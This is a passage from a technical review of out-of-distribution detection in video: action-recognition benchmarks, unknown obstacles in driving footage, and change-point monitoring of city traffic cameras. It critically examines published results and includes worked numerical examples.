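A high far-OOD AUROC doesn't necessarily show that a detector recognises new actions. With HMDB51 as the known dataset, the energy score has an AUROC of 97.70% on EPIC-Kitchens. But HMDB51 consists of film and YouTube clips, while EPIC-Kitchens shows a cook's own hands from above, so a detector could separate the two by viewpoint alone. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their far-OOD tests contain both semantic and domain shift.

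The advantage largely disappears when the unknown clips resemble the known ones. On UCF101, which also comes from YouTube, the same detector has an AUROC of 87.95%, barely above its 87.46% on the near-OOD test within HMDB51. With Kinetics-600 as the known collection, far-OOD tests can even be harder than near-OOD tests. Energy has an AUROC of 71.49% on UCF101 and 71.75% on HMDB51, compared with 75.49% on unknown classes from Kinetics-600 itself. This may be because the far-OOD classifier learns 229 classes instead of 129.

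The existing clips would allow a cleaner experiment. Dong and colleagues removed eight classes from HMDB51, including pouring, because they also occur in EPIC-Kitchens or HAC. If pouring stayed among the known classes, the detector could score EPIC-Kitchens clips of both pouring and unknown actions. If it flagged both equally often, it would be detecting the change of dataset rather than the unknown actions.

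Detectors can also miss an unknown action when its scenery resembles that of a known class, as in the static bias described earlier. Doorenbos and colleagues show a clip of a sword fight in a gym, which three detectors rated as clearly known. The known classes included drawing a sword and dribbling, which often takes place in a gym.

### DPU and a failed reproduction

A2D pushes the video and flow predictions apart equally on every training clip. Li, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue in *DPU* that this harms typical examples, where the two should agree. The evidence for harm is weak. In the far-OOD experiments by Dong and colleagues, A2D and NP-Mix lowered accuracy on known actions from 87.23% to 86.89% with HMDB51, but raised it from 73.14% to 73.67% with Kinetics-600.

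DPU, short for dynamic prototype updating, keeps a running centre for each class, called a prototype, and updates it faster when the clips of that class in a training batch are consistent. A separate training objective draws clips of the same class together. DPU then scales the push towards disagreement by

μ × (1 − sigmoid(F · P))

where F is the clip's video features, P is the prototype and μ sets the overall strength. If F · P is 0, the factor after μ is 0.5. If it is 2, the factor falls to 0.12, so a clip close to its class centre gets a much weaker push.

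Li and colleagues report small gains over A2D with NP-Mix in the near-OOD tests. Energy's AUROC rises from 88.91% to 89.52% on HMDB51 and from 77.11% to 77.40% on Kinetics-600, but falls slightly on UCF101. Some of the reported far-OOD gains are very large. For three of these, the table compares the reported share of unknown actions accepted with the share Doorenbos and colleagues measured when they ran the official DPU code with three random seeds.

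| Known → unknown collection, score | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 → Kinetics-600, ViM | 0.01 | 8.5 |
| Kinetics-600 → UCF101, ViM | 16.86 | 59.2 |
| Kinetics-600 → UCF101, nearest neighbour | 20.83 | 57.7 |

Doorenbos and colleagues describe their reruns as very similar to the published results, but they compare the two only for scores based on probabilities or logits. The discrepancies in the table are far larger than the variation between their seeds, which was below four points. DPU also no longer leads in their near-OOD reruns. With the best probability- or logit-based score for each dataset, it averages 83.0% AUROC, against 84.1% for A2D with NP-Mix.

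The pretrained weights may have contributed to the large far-OOD gains. Li and colleagues state that their feature extractor was trained on Kinetics-600, although they cite the paper for the original Kinetics collection. If the statement is right, the extractor may already have learned from the clips that the first row treats as unknown. Their near-OOD results also probably contain a copying error, because two different scores, ReAct and ASH, have identical values in all twelve columns. The far-OOD gains therefore need independent confirmation.

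### Newer detectors and language models

The detector by Doorenbos and colleagues combines the breakdown of the weighted sum, the distance in directions where known clips hardly vary, and the joint logits. On networks trained with DPU, with Kinetics-600 as the known collection, it reaches an average far-OOD AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 86.0% for the best other score.

The signal designed for multiple inputs contributes little to the improvement. When HAC is the unknown dataset, the detector accepts 41.6% of unknown actions with the signal and 41.7% without it. In the Kinetics-600 near-OOD test, the figures are 64.0% and 64.8%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement comes from combining feature distance with logits, as ViM already does for photographs.

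Near-OOD detection on Kinetics-600 has hardly improved. The new detector's AUROC is 77.0%, compared with 76.16% for plain softmax in the original benchmark, and it still accepts 63% of unknown actions as known. Far-OOD results have improved more since 2024, but in those tests the unknown clips come from a different dataset, which can make them easier to detect.

No score performs best on every dataset, so *M3OOD* (2025) proposes choosing the detector automatically for each dataset. An operator can't choose one by comparing AUROCs, because examples of the unknown actions are not available in advance.

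Models that match video to text could avoid training a classifier on a fixed list of actions. *Motion-Guided Semantic Alignment with Negative Prompts for Zero-Shot Video Action Recognition* (2026) adapts CLIP to video using Kinetics-400. Without training on the test collections, the model identifies the correct action in 55.2% of HMDB51 clips and 82.2% of UCF101 clips. In these tests the model chooses from a list that includes the correct name, whereas MultiOOD tests whether a detector can flag clips whose action is not on the list. A fair test would give the model only the 25 known names from HMDB51 and score how well it flags clips of the other 26 actions. Even then, the captions used to train CLIP may have included those 26 actions.

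## Unknown objects in driving video

Each clip in MultiOOD has a single label, but a street scene can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. If a deer stands on an otherwise ordinary road, a driving system has to identify which part of the image is unfamiliar. Some methods therefore score boxes around objects, and others score every pixel. Video can help during training by supplying examples of unfamiliar objects, or at test time by letting methods link detections across frames.

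### Why one score per picture is too coarse

Rai and colleagues used a version of SOS, a set of road videos described below, in which random guessing has an AUPR of 0.89%, so unknown obstacles cover about 0.9% of the scored pixels. If those pixels had an OOD score of 0.9 and all others 0.05, the average over the image would rise only from 0.05 to 0.058, a change that slightly different lighting could also cause.

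Scores computed over the whole picture suit changes that affect the whole picture. A benchmark presented in April 2026 at AST, a conference on software testing, compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families work differently: one rebuilds the picture and measures the error, one estimates the density of the training data, one measures an input's distance from that data, and one uses generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures. The OOD inputs came from three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which alter a picture to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors were the most reliable and density-based ones came close, while the other two families gave less consistent results.

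None of those seven conditions puts an unknown object on the road, so the ranking may not hold for objects such as deer. The benchmark's abstract also describes the inputs as images and doesn't mention using frame order, so its findings concern single images rather than sequences. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise scores whole inputs, by their density in the feature space of large pretrained vision networks, and reports that these features are clearly better at detecting distribution shifts.

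### STUD: training on objects from neighbouring frames

An object detector such as Faster R-CNN draws boxes and classifies each one, so it can give a deer its own score, but it can also call the deer a pedestrian with high confidence. In *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) try to prevent this with a method called STUD (spatial-temporal unknown distillation). It turns the many unlabeled objects in driving footage, such as billboards, traffic cones and street lights, into training examples without anyone having to label them.

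For each labelled object in a frame, STUD samples three other frames, each at most nine frames away. The network proposes boxes in those frames, and STUD keeps the ones whose energy lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This removes many boxes that probably show known objects or plain background. STUD then computes the squared distance sⱼ between the labelled object's features and those of each remaining box, and mixes the boxes' features hⱼ:

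ô = Σ αⱼ hⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose the labelled object is a car and the boxes show a van, a tree and a billboard at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the weighted combination is mostly billboard and matches no real object. STUD uses this combination as an artificial unknown.

Training converts the energy E of every known object and artificial unknown into a probability of being known:

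p = 1 / (1 + exp(θE))

The loss is −log p for known objects and −log(1 − p) for artificial ones. With θ = 1, an energy of −3 gives p = 0.95 and an energy of 1 gives p = 0.27, so training pushes the energies of known objects below zero and those of artificial unknowns above it. As with OpenTAL's uncertainty, this score ranks inputs the same way the energy does when θ is positive, so any advantage must come from the training.

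Du and colleagues trained detectors separately on BDD100K, a set of driving videos, and YouTube-VIS, a set of general videos. They took the unknown objects from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and nuImages, a set of driving images, after removing overlapping classes. The table shows the BDD100K results as percentages. FPR95 is the share of unknown objects accepted as known, and CSI is a self-supervised method.

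| Method | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, nuImages | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.32 | 59.21 | 90.11 | 93.98 |
| Energy | 73.75 | 67.08 | 78.36 | 86.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.95 | 68.94 | 63.06 | 79.02 |
| CSI | 80.85 | 72.59 | 69.38 | 80.06 |
| STUD | 85.67 | 75.67 | 52.18 | 77.57 |

STUD lowers accuracy on known objects only slightly, with mean average precision falling from 31.0 to 30.5. Its main claim, a reduction in FPR95 of over 10 points compared with the best earlier method, holds in only one of the four tests. In the others, the reduction is 7.9, 1.5 and 0.4 points. The 1.5-point reduction is for BDD100K and nuImages, the pairing closest to real driving, and is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.0 points between STUD's runs. On that pairing, STUD still accepts 78% of the unknown objects as known.

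Video also accounts for only part of STUD's gain over plain energy. Du and colleagues tested a version that needs no video, making unknowns by adding Gaussian noise to the features of known objects. Its AUROC was 83.64% on COCO and 71.50% on nuImages, achieving about five sixths of STUD's gain on COCO and half on nuImages. When STUD drew frames from the entire video instead of nearby ones, its COCO AUROC fell to 80.35%, below the noise version. Most of the benefit on COCO seems to come from training against some kind of artificial unknown, with nearby frames adding a few points.

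These comparisons use the same unknown objects as the main test, and the settings Du and colleagues adopted perform best in each. Reducing the weight of the extra loss from 0.05 to 0.04 raises FPR95 on COCO from 52% to 60%. If they chose those settings based on these results, the main figures are optimistic.

STUD trains on video but scores each image separately at test time, so it has no way to link sightings of the same deer across frames. The COCO photographs used to test it also contain no motion.

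The test also leaves out unknown objects that the network never finds, such as a deer it draws no box around. *Open-set object detection* (2024) points out that methods of this type classify objects already detected, whereas open-set detection also requires locating the unknown ones. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended road-anomaly benchmarks to individual objects and found that both detecting and segmenting them remain unsolved. On that benchmark, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports that VOS, the earlier method whose loss STUD adopts, finds very few unknown objects. An ordinary detector did better than VOS on every dataset when each of its detections was counted as unknown. STUD may do better than VOS, but its AUROC doesn't measure how many unknown objects it finds.

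### SOS and CWL: obstacles on the road

Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*, address a task in which video matters at test time. A system should detect an unknown object as early as possible, mark its pixels and keep the same identity number on it until it leaves the picture. They count an object as OOD if its class is unknown, or if it is familiar but looks decisively different from the training examples. The obstacles in their real test videos are all of the first kind, because their classes are missing from Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street scenes.

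Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) has 20 real recordings with 13 types of obstacle, including bags, umbrellas and toys. Annotators labeled every eighth frame, 1,129 in all, and the evaluation covers only the road. CARLA-WildLife (CWL) has 26 simulated sequences with 18 types of obstacle, such as dogs and canoes, and labels for every frame.

An average SOS recording has 56 labelled frames and lasts about 18 seconds at 25 frames a second. The vehicle starts only 20 metres from the obstacle, so it must approach at roughly walking pace. At 50 km/h it would cover that distance in 36 frames. The slow approach makes tracking easier because the obstacle hardly moves in the image between frames.

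The baseline first runs an image-based detector on single frames. Its segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel and is trained further on COCO objects to spread its probabilities evenly over unfamiliar things. The OOD score is the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Pixels with scores above a threshold form connected regions, and a logistic regression removes regions whose size, position and uncertainty resemble those of earlier false detections.

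| | SOS | CWL |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel AUPR | 85.56 | 79.54 |
| Pixel FPR95 | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Object F1 | 35.84 | 45.46 |
| MOTA | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Obstacles mostly / partly / hardly tracked | 9 / 14 / 3 | 24 / 30 / 8 |

FPR95 here treats OOD as the positive class, so on SOS the detector falsely flags 1.26% of road pixels when it detects 95% of obstacle pixels. Even at this low rate, about 60% of the flagged pixels would be false, because the obstacles are so small. F1, which combines missed and false objects and is averaged over several overlap requirements, is far lower than one would expect from the pixel results. Maag and colleagues also optimised the entropy threshold separately for each dataset, at 0.72 for SOS and 0.81 for CWL, which is not possible for a car on an unfamiliar street.

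### From detections to tracks

The tracker needs no training. It merges nearby regions within a frame, then matches each region to one in the previous frame if their centres are close or they overlap enough. It uses linear regression on earlier positions to keep track of an obstacle through short gaps, such as when something hides it. Any unmatched region gets a new identity.

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is 1 minus the number of false detections, misses and identity changes per true object, counted over all frames. A system that reports nothing scores 0 because it misses every object. The baseline scores slightly below 0 on SOS, which Maag and colleagues attribute to false detections. It still tracks 23 of the 26 obstacles for at least a fifth of their time in view, and on average it tracks an obstacle for about 55% of the frames in which the obstacle appears.

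Tracking can remove some of those false detections, commonly by dropping every track shorter than ten frames. In the invented example below, a camera recording 25 frames a second is mounted on a car moving at 50 km/h, so the car travels 0.56 metres per frame. It reaches both boxes just after frame 30.

| What the detector flags | Frames | Track length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on wet asphalt | 12 | 1 | Correctly removed |
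| Manhole cover | 5–20 | 16 | Wrongly kept |
| Cardboard box, first flagged at 15 metres | 4–30 | 27 | Kept, confirmed in frame 13 |
| Cardboard box, first flagged at 5 metres | 22–30 | 9 | Wrongly removed |

The rule removes the glare, but it also removes the box that the detector detected late. It keeps the other box, but the car is only 10 metres away by the time the track reaches ten frames. Braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 12 metres, so the car stops in time only if it brakes at the first detection instead of waiting for confirmation. Requiring fewer frames for nearby obstacles would reduce this danger but cause more false braking.

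Persistence does not help reject the manhole cover, which is in the same place in every frame. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, handle such cases by discarding any region whose estimated depth matches that of the surrounding road. This raised F1 on SOS from 23.02% to 33.65%. They estimate depth from a single image, so this cue is not temporal.

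### Finding earlier encounters

After a collision with a dog, engineers may want to find every earlier recording in which their cars encountered a dog. Maag and colleagues group similar obstacles without labels by cropping each detected region, computing its features with an image network and clustering the results. Removing regions from tracks shorter than ten frames before clustering reduced the average number of object classes per cluster on the SOS dataset from 2.5 to 1.8. But this filter also removed 38% of the regions, and the clustering measures do not penalise the loss of real obstacles.

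In *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2024) let the engineer search by typing a word such as "dog" instead. Their detector uses the RbA ("rejected by all") score, which is high for pixels that fit no known class. They drop tracks shorter than ten frames, then use CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the query and each crop of a detected object. If any crop in a track is similar enough, the system retrieves the whole track. A clear view at close range can therefore bring back distant frames in which the dog is a few pixels wide. However, a long false track also has many chances to match by accident.

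The table shows how errors in detection affect retrieval on SOS.

| Version | Object F1 | MOTA | Retrieval AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 53.58 | 0.36 | 52.44 |
| Without the filter for false regions | 19.68 | −1.57 | 24.29 |
| With the true road area supplied | 68.94 | 0.68 | 65.01 |
| With perfect detections and tracks | – | – | 81.85 |

Supplying the true road area helps because the network often mistakes pavement for road and then reports objects on it. Retrieval falls short of 100% even with perfect detections, so matching words to crops also causes errors. Shoeb and colleagues found that searching with crops worked much better than searching with full pictures, in which the obstacle takes up little space. Tracking improved retrieval further, but they tested this only with perfect detections.

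Pixel scores predict these results poorly. On WOS, a companion set of 44 real recordings in which most obstacles move, the entropy detector has a slightly higher pixel AUPR than RbA (94.92% against 93.76%) but a much lower retrieval AUPR (26.03% against 58.83%). On SOS, Shoeb and colleagues obtained a MOTA of 0.32 with the entropy detector, while the original result was −0.08, although its pixel scores hardly changed. The difference is probably due to their different post-processing.

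### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 baseline is no longer the best tracker. The figures below come from a comparison that Varghese and colleagues published in September 2026. WOS, which had no labels in 2022, now has 938 labelled frames.

| Method | Pixel AUPR, SOS | MOTA, SOS | Pixel AUPR, WOS | MOTA, WOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy baseline | 85.20 | 0.32 | 94.92 | 0.13 |
| RbA | 89.47 | 0.36 | 93.76 | 0.23 |
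| PixOOD | 94.76 | 0.41 | 97.57 | 0.00 |
| UNO-SAM2 | 90.21 | 0.44 | 88.10 | 0.37 |
| Varghese and colleagues | 93.34 | −0.03 | 74.27 | −0.03 |

PixOOD has the best pixel score on WOS, but its MOTA is no better than that of a system that reports nothing. UNO-SAM2 has the best tracking results on both datasets. It uses SAM 2, a large segmentation model that can carry an object's outline from frame to frame. However, UNO-SAM2 uses future frames, so a moving car could not run it live. The method by Varghese and colleagues matches regions only by their overlap with the previous frame, which often fails when an obstacle moves quickly.

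All these systems first detect obstacles in single frames. Rai and colleagues instead adapted SAM 2 to process several frames together. On SOS, their network falsely flagged 3.69% of background pixels when detecting 95% of obstacle pixels, against 7.67% for RbA, the best image method, but three image methods had a higher object F1. The network's pixel AUPR fell from 65.29% with two frames to 16.92% with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames, about a third of a second apart, were too weakly related.

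The evidence for using video is stronger on their own dataset, AsRO, whose recordings average 1,193 frames. The adapted SAM 2 wrongly flagged 3.90% of background pixels there, compared with 64.62% for the better of two image methods. SAM 2's training on millions of object outlines could explain part of the difference, but two video networks without that training also did much better than the image methods, at 21.69% and 29.81%. None of the methods could reliably find whole obstacles, and none had an object F1 above 0.48%.

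## City traffic cameras watched as continuous streams

A car passes an unknown object within seconds, but a fixed traffic camera can face the same scaffolding all day. Its operator wants one alarm when the scaffolding goes up, not a new one every few minutes, and no alarms while the street is normal. In *STREAM-OOD*, Khalili, Bardey and Smyth (2026) built a monitor for this task and tested it on video from New York. Much of their method concerns how to turn a detector's long series of correlated frame scores into a few useful alarms.

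### 1,440 hours from 30 intersections

The footage comes from 30 intersections, with an average of 48 hours from each. Khalili and colleagues marked 679 OOD events in it, each as a continuous interval. The events include sustained rain, construction work, tilted cameras, partly covered lenses and rare vehicles such as forklifts. They added tilt and covered lenses artificially to some real recordings to get more cases of these faults. Normal traffic includes six vehicle types, from taxis to school buses, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every vehicle that isn't a car.

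The events last from about three minutes to more than 12 hours. They total 701 hours and average just over an hour each. The test therefore measures how well a monitor detects lasting changes. A forklift that crosses the junction in ten seconds is also novel, but an alarm for it might count as false because the crossing is far shorter than any labelled event. Whether rain should count as OOD depends on the camera's purpose, which the next section discusses.

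### One score per frame

The monitor uses CLIP to turn each frame into features and keeps CLIP's weights frozen. It compares the features with a reference built from normal frames, without assuming that normal features follow any particular distribution. The result is a novelty score S, which it standardises:

Z = (S − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score on normal footage, so a Z of 3 means the score is three standard deviations above that mean.

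For comparison, Khalili and colleagues applied nine image-based detectors, including maximum softmax probability, energy and ViM, to frozen CLIP features. The simplest way to use such a detector on a stream is to compare each frame's score with a fixed threshold. A slightly better way is to smooth the scores first with an exponential moving average, which moves a small part of the way towards each new score.

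CLIP processes each frame separately, so this system's temporal cue is how long the score stays raised, rather than motion. A small rise that lasts for many frames is stronger evidence than one high value.

Khalili and colleagues also tested a small transformer that predicts the next score from a window of 32 frames. They trained it on normal streams and used its prediction error as the OOD score. This may work well at the start of an event, but after 32 frames of steady rain, the window contains only scores from rainy frames, and the next score may be easy to predict.

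### When the reference absorbs the event

A fixed reference goes out of date as the light and the seasons change, so the monitor updates it with recent frames. This can cause contamination, in which OOD frames enter the reference and start to count as normal. Suppose scaffolding raises the score by three standard deviations, and the monitor, at one frame a second, moves the reference 0.1% of the way towards each new frame. The difference halves after about 12 minutes and is only 0.08 standard deviations after an hour, so the alarm does not go off during the remaining 11 hours of a 12-hour event. When workers take the scaffolding down, the monitor scores the ordinary street as novel.

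STREAM-OOD limits contamination of the reference with a conformal gate. Such a gate converts each new score into a conformal p-value, as CODiT does, and keeps frames with very small p-values out of the reference. It would exclude the frames showing the scaffolding, so the reference would not change.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* uses a simpler rule that keeps any frame that raises an alarm out of the reference, so a covered lens is never treated as normal once detected. The rule does not protect against changes that the detector misses. In a test with artificially shifted or rotated views, the detector raised an alarm in only 3 of 80 sequences, so frames from the other 77 could enter the reference. Comparing each frame directly with a clean one detected the change in 77 of the 80 sequences, but it also raised alarms in 31% of the clean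 sequences.

Slow changes can pass through any such gate. If thickening drizzle raises the score by 0.0005 standard deviations per frame, the reference in the example above follows about half a standard deviation behind, and the gate stays open even though the score rises by 1.8 standard deviations in an hour. The opposite error occurs when dusk falls faster than the reference can follow. The gate closes, the reference stays at its daytime level, and the alarm may last until morning.

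As with CODiT, correlated frames break the assumption behind conformal p-values. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data should not matter. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows how much harm a violation can do when models keep adapting to their own data stream. It replayed a conformal martingale, which accumulates evidence like the gambler's capital described earlier, on streams with no injected change. In all 180 runs, the martingale crossed its alarm level before the point where a change would have begun. Modifications that removed these false alarms also left the gate mostly unresponsive to a real change. STREAM-OOD uses its gate differently, to control updates, but the result is a reason to check how often the gate closes on real footage.

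### CUSUM on nine frames

Statisticians call the underlying problem quickest change detection: noticing that a stream's distribution has shifted as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s. It keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed an allowance k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

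CUSUM raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold b. If scores follow a normal distribution and an event raises their mean by a known amount, the best k is half that amount. In this invented example, the event starts at frame 5 and raises the mean from 0 to 2, so k is 1. The threshold b is 4.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.3 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
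| C | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The high score at frame 2 has no lasting effect, because the next low score returns the total to zero. The alarm comes at frame 8, three frames after the event starts, and continues at frame 9. A detector that flags every frame with a score above 2.3 would instead raise three separate alarms, at frames 2, 6 and 8, and the first would be false.

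*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that CUSUM minimises the worst-case detection delay when the time of the change is unknown. Zeng, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Summaries*, state the goal as a short delay subject to a minimum average time between false alarms. When scores are independent, raising the threshold b lengthens the delay roughly in proportion but makes false alarms exponentially rarer. On a street, one misjudged lorry can raise a hundred scores in a row, so the same added delay prevents fewer false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* makes the related objection that CUSUM assumes the noise is stationary or known, and in urban driving it is neither.

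CUSUM also needs a rule for ending an alarm. After an hour of rain at one frame a second, the total in this example would be about 3,600. It would then fall by about 1 per frame, so the alarm would continue for almost an hour after the rain stopped. Resetting the total to zero after every alarm avoids this, but can split one event into many alarms.

A CUSUM of this form detects only a rise in the average score. If a loose mount makes the score swing between −2 and 2, the average stays at zero and the running total stays small. Zeng and colleagues address such changes by comparing the whole distribution of values in successive batches, because averages and similar summaries can miss a change in the distribution's shape.

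### Run lengths and a learned hazard

STREAM-OOD replaces CUSUM with Bayesian online change-point detection. A regime is a stretch of video with stable statistics, and the run length r is the number of frames since the current regime began. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them with each new frame. The hazard H is the probability that a new regime starts at this frame:

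new regime: P(rₜ = 0) ∝ Hₜ × P(Zₜ | rₜ = 0)

same regime: P(rₜ = r + 1) ∝ P(rₜ₋₁ = r) × (1 − Hₜ) × P(Zₜ | rₜ = r + 1)

The sign ∝ means the method divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Suppose a long normal regime has scores with mean 0 and variance 1. A new regime has the same variance but an unknown mean, which the method assumes follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 8. Then three frames in a row each score 3. The table shows the probability that the normal regime has ended.

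| Hazard | After one frame | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Making the hazard a hundred times smaller delays detection by about one frame. In return, a single odd frame has almost no effect.

With a constant hazard H, regimes last 1/H frames on average. A hazard of 0.01, one of the baselines in the STREAM-OOD tests, gives an average of 100 frames, which is four seconds at 25 frames a second and 100 seconds at one frame a second. The labelled events last an hour on average, so this hazard is far too high at either frame rate.

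Khalili and colleagues let the hazard vary. A small neural network computes it at every frame from the current score, the score's change since the last frame, its moving average and the state of the conformal gate. They trained the network on labelled streams to predict whether a regime boundary occurs at each frame. The hazard can therefore stay low on a quiet street and rise when the score jumps.

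The change in score since the last frame can be very informative when successive scores are correlated. If their correlation is 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45. A sudden rise of 2 is two standard deviations for the score but 4.5 for the difference. A covered lens can cause such a jump, whereas slowly thickening rain does not, so the learned hazard may help most with abrupt events.

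This design has two drawbacks. The network needs labelled examples of events, while CUSUM does not. It also uses the current score twice. A hazard should be the probability of a change estimated before the new score arrives, but this one already depends on that score, and the recursion then multiplies it by the probability of the same score. The output is still useful for ranking, but a value of 0.95 cannot be read as a 95% chance that something has changed.

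### Measuring alarms instead of frames

Khalili and colleagues use four event-level measures. An alert is an unbroken run of flagged frames.

- **Time to detect** is the number of frames from the start of an event to the first flagged frame within it, averaged over events. A missed event counts as its full length.
- **False alarms per hour** is the number of alerts that overlap no event, divided by the hours of normal video.
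- **Fragmentation** is the average number of alerts that overlap an event. The ideal is 1.
- **Stability** is the average share of an event's duration that alerts cover.

AUROC ignores the order of frames, so detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on these measures. For example, suppose a camera records an hour of normal video and then an hour of rain, at one frame a second. Within each hour, three hypothetical detectors produce the same set of scores in different orders, so their AUROC is identical. At the chosen threshold, each flags 36 normal frames and 3,240 of the 3,600 rainy ones.

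| Detector | Time to detect | False alarms per hour | Fragmentation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the last six minutes of rain; false flags in one run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Misses the first six minutes of rain; false flags in one run | 360 frames | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Misses every tenth frame of rain; false flags scattered singly | 0 | 36 | 360 | 0.90 |

An operator could work with the first detector and would soon switch off the third.

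However, an alarm that never stops gets a perfect result on all four measures if the recording contains an event. Its delay is zero, it covers every event completely with one alert, and that alert doesn't count as false because it overlaps an event. For the same reason, an alert that starts an hour too early isn't penalized. A missed event even lowers average fragmentation, because no alert overlaps it. Reporting the share of normal time spent under alarm would fix most of these problems.

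Traffic researchers have also measured timing by estimating when an incident began. *An Efficient Approach for Anomaly Detection in Traffic Videos*, an entry in the 2021 AI City Challenge, combined sequential change detection with a backward search for the anomaly's start. It reached an F1 of 0.92 and came fourth. An accurate start time is useful for an incident log, but it does not show how long an operator waited for the alarm.

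### CUSUM against the learned hazard

Khalili and colleagues compared four ways of turning the standardised scores into alarms. They then tested the learned hazard on ten intersections that were not in its training data. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Time to detect | False alarms per hour | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
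| Tuned fixed hazard | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Learned hazard, unseen intersections | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

All the methods use the same kind of score stream, so the gains come from the decision rule rather than from better image features. Khalili and colleagues also state that CUSUM detects events sooner than thresholding single frames. The learned hazard has a shorter delay and fewer false alarms than CUSUM. A different CUSUM threshold could not reverse this, because raising it enough to reach 1.6 false alarms an hour would lengthen the delay. Compared with the tuned fixed hazard, which is the fairer Bayesian comparison, learning the hazard reduces the delay by 9% and both false alarms and fragmentation by 24%.

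The results give the delay without a unit. It is defined in frames, but an average of 3.0 frames is hard to believe at ordinary frame rates. At one frame a second, missing a single event of average length would add more than five frames to the mean over all 679 events, so the monitor would have to miss almost nothing and notice rain and scaffolding within seconds. Either the monitor samples frames far apart, perhaps one a minute, or the figures are in another unit. Readers can use them to rank the methods, but not to work out how many seconds an operator would wait.

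Stability on the training intersections is 0.89, so an average event has no active alert for 11% of its duration. Because the delay is short, most of this loss must come from gaps or from alerts that end too early, unless the delay is really in minutes. A three-minute delay would account for about 5% of an hour-long event.

Performance declined only slightly on unseen intersections, with stability falling to 0.87, which is good evidence that the hazard network did not just memorise particular streets. Its only inputs are four numbers derived from the score, so it had little opportunity to do so. The comparison with CUSUM is less complete, since the main learned-hazard result comes from the 20 intersections that also supplied the training data, and there is no CUSUM result for the unseen ones. The data are also split by intersection, so tilted cameras and rain can occur in both the training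 and test sets. The test therefore does not show how the learned hazard would respond to a kind of change absent from its training labels, such as smoke.

### A lower bound on the delay

Even the best rule needs time to distinguish an event from an unlucky run of normal scores. Khalili and colleagues give a lower bound for any rule that keeps the probability of a false alarm at ε, valid as ε becomes small:

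average delay ≥ ln(1/ε) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one OOD score provides against the normal distribution. For two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by δ, D equals δ²/2. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Rise in the mean score (δ) | Evidence per frame (D) | Lower bound on delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.2 frames |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 frames |
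| 3 | 4.5 | 1.0 frame |

The hazard does not appear in the formula. It changes how the monitor weighs the evidence, but not how much evidence the scores contain, so learning it can bring a monitor closer to the bound but not past it. Khalili and colleagues accept this, so their claim that learning weakens the link between delay and false alarms is subject to that limit. A better image score would lower the bound. For example, raising δ from 1 to 2 cuts it by three quarters. A rain gauge could also lower the bound for detecting rain, because it adds information that the scores lack.

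These numbers also depend on frames being independent. If consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, each frame after the initial jump adds only about a nineteenth as much evidence as an independent frame would. A change that begins too gradually to cause a jump can therefore take far longer to detect than the table indicates.

### Two days per camera, half of them abnormal

The New York footage is private, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison or check the labels. An average of two days per camera is too short to show whether the reference still works when the season changes. If several cameras recorded the same rainstorm, their events are not independent, and the 679 events may represent far fewer separate situations. Testing on ten new intersections does little to solve this problem, because they are in the same city and may share its weather and equipment.

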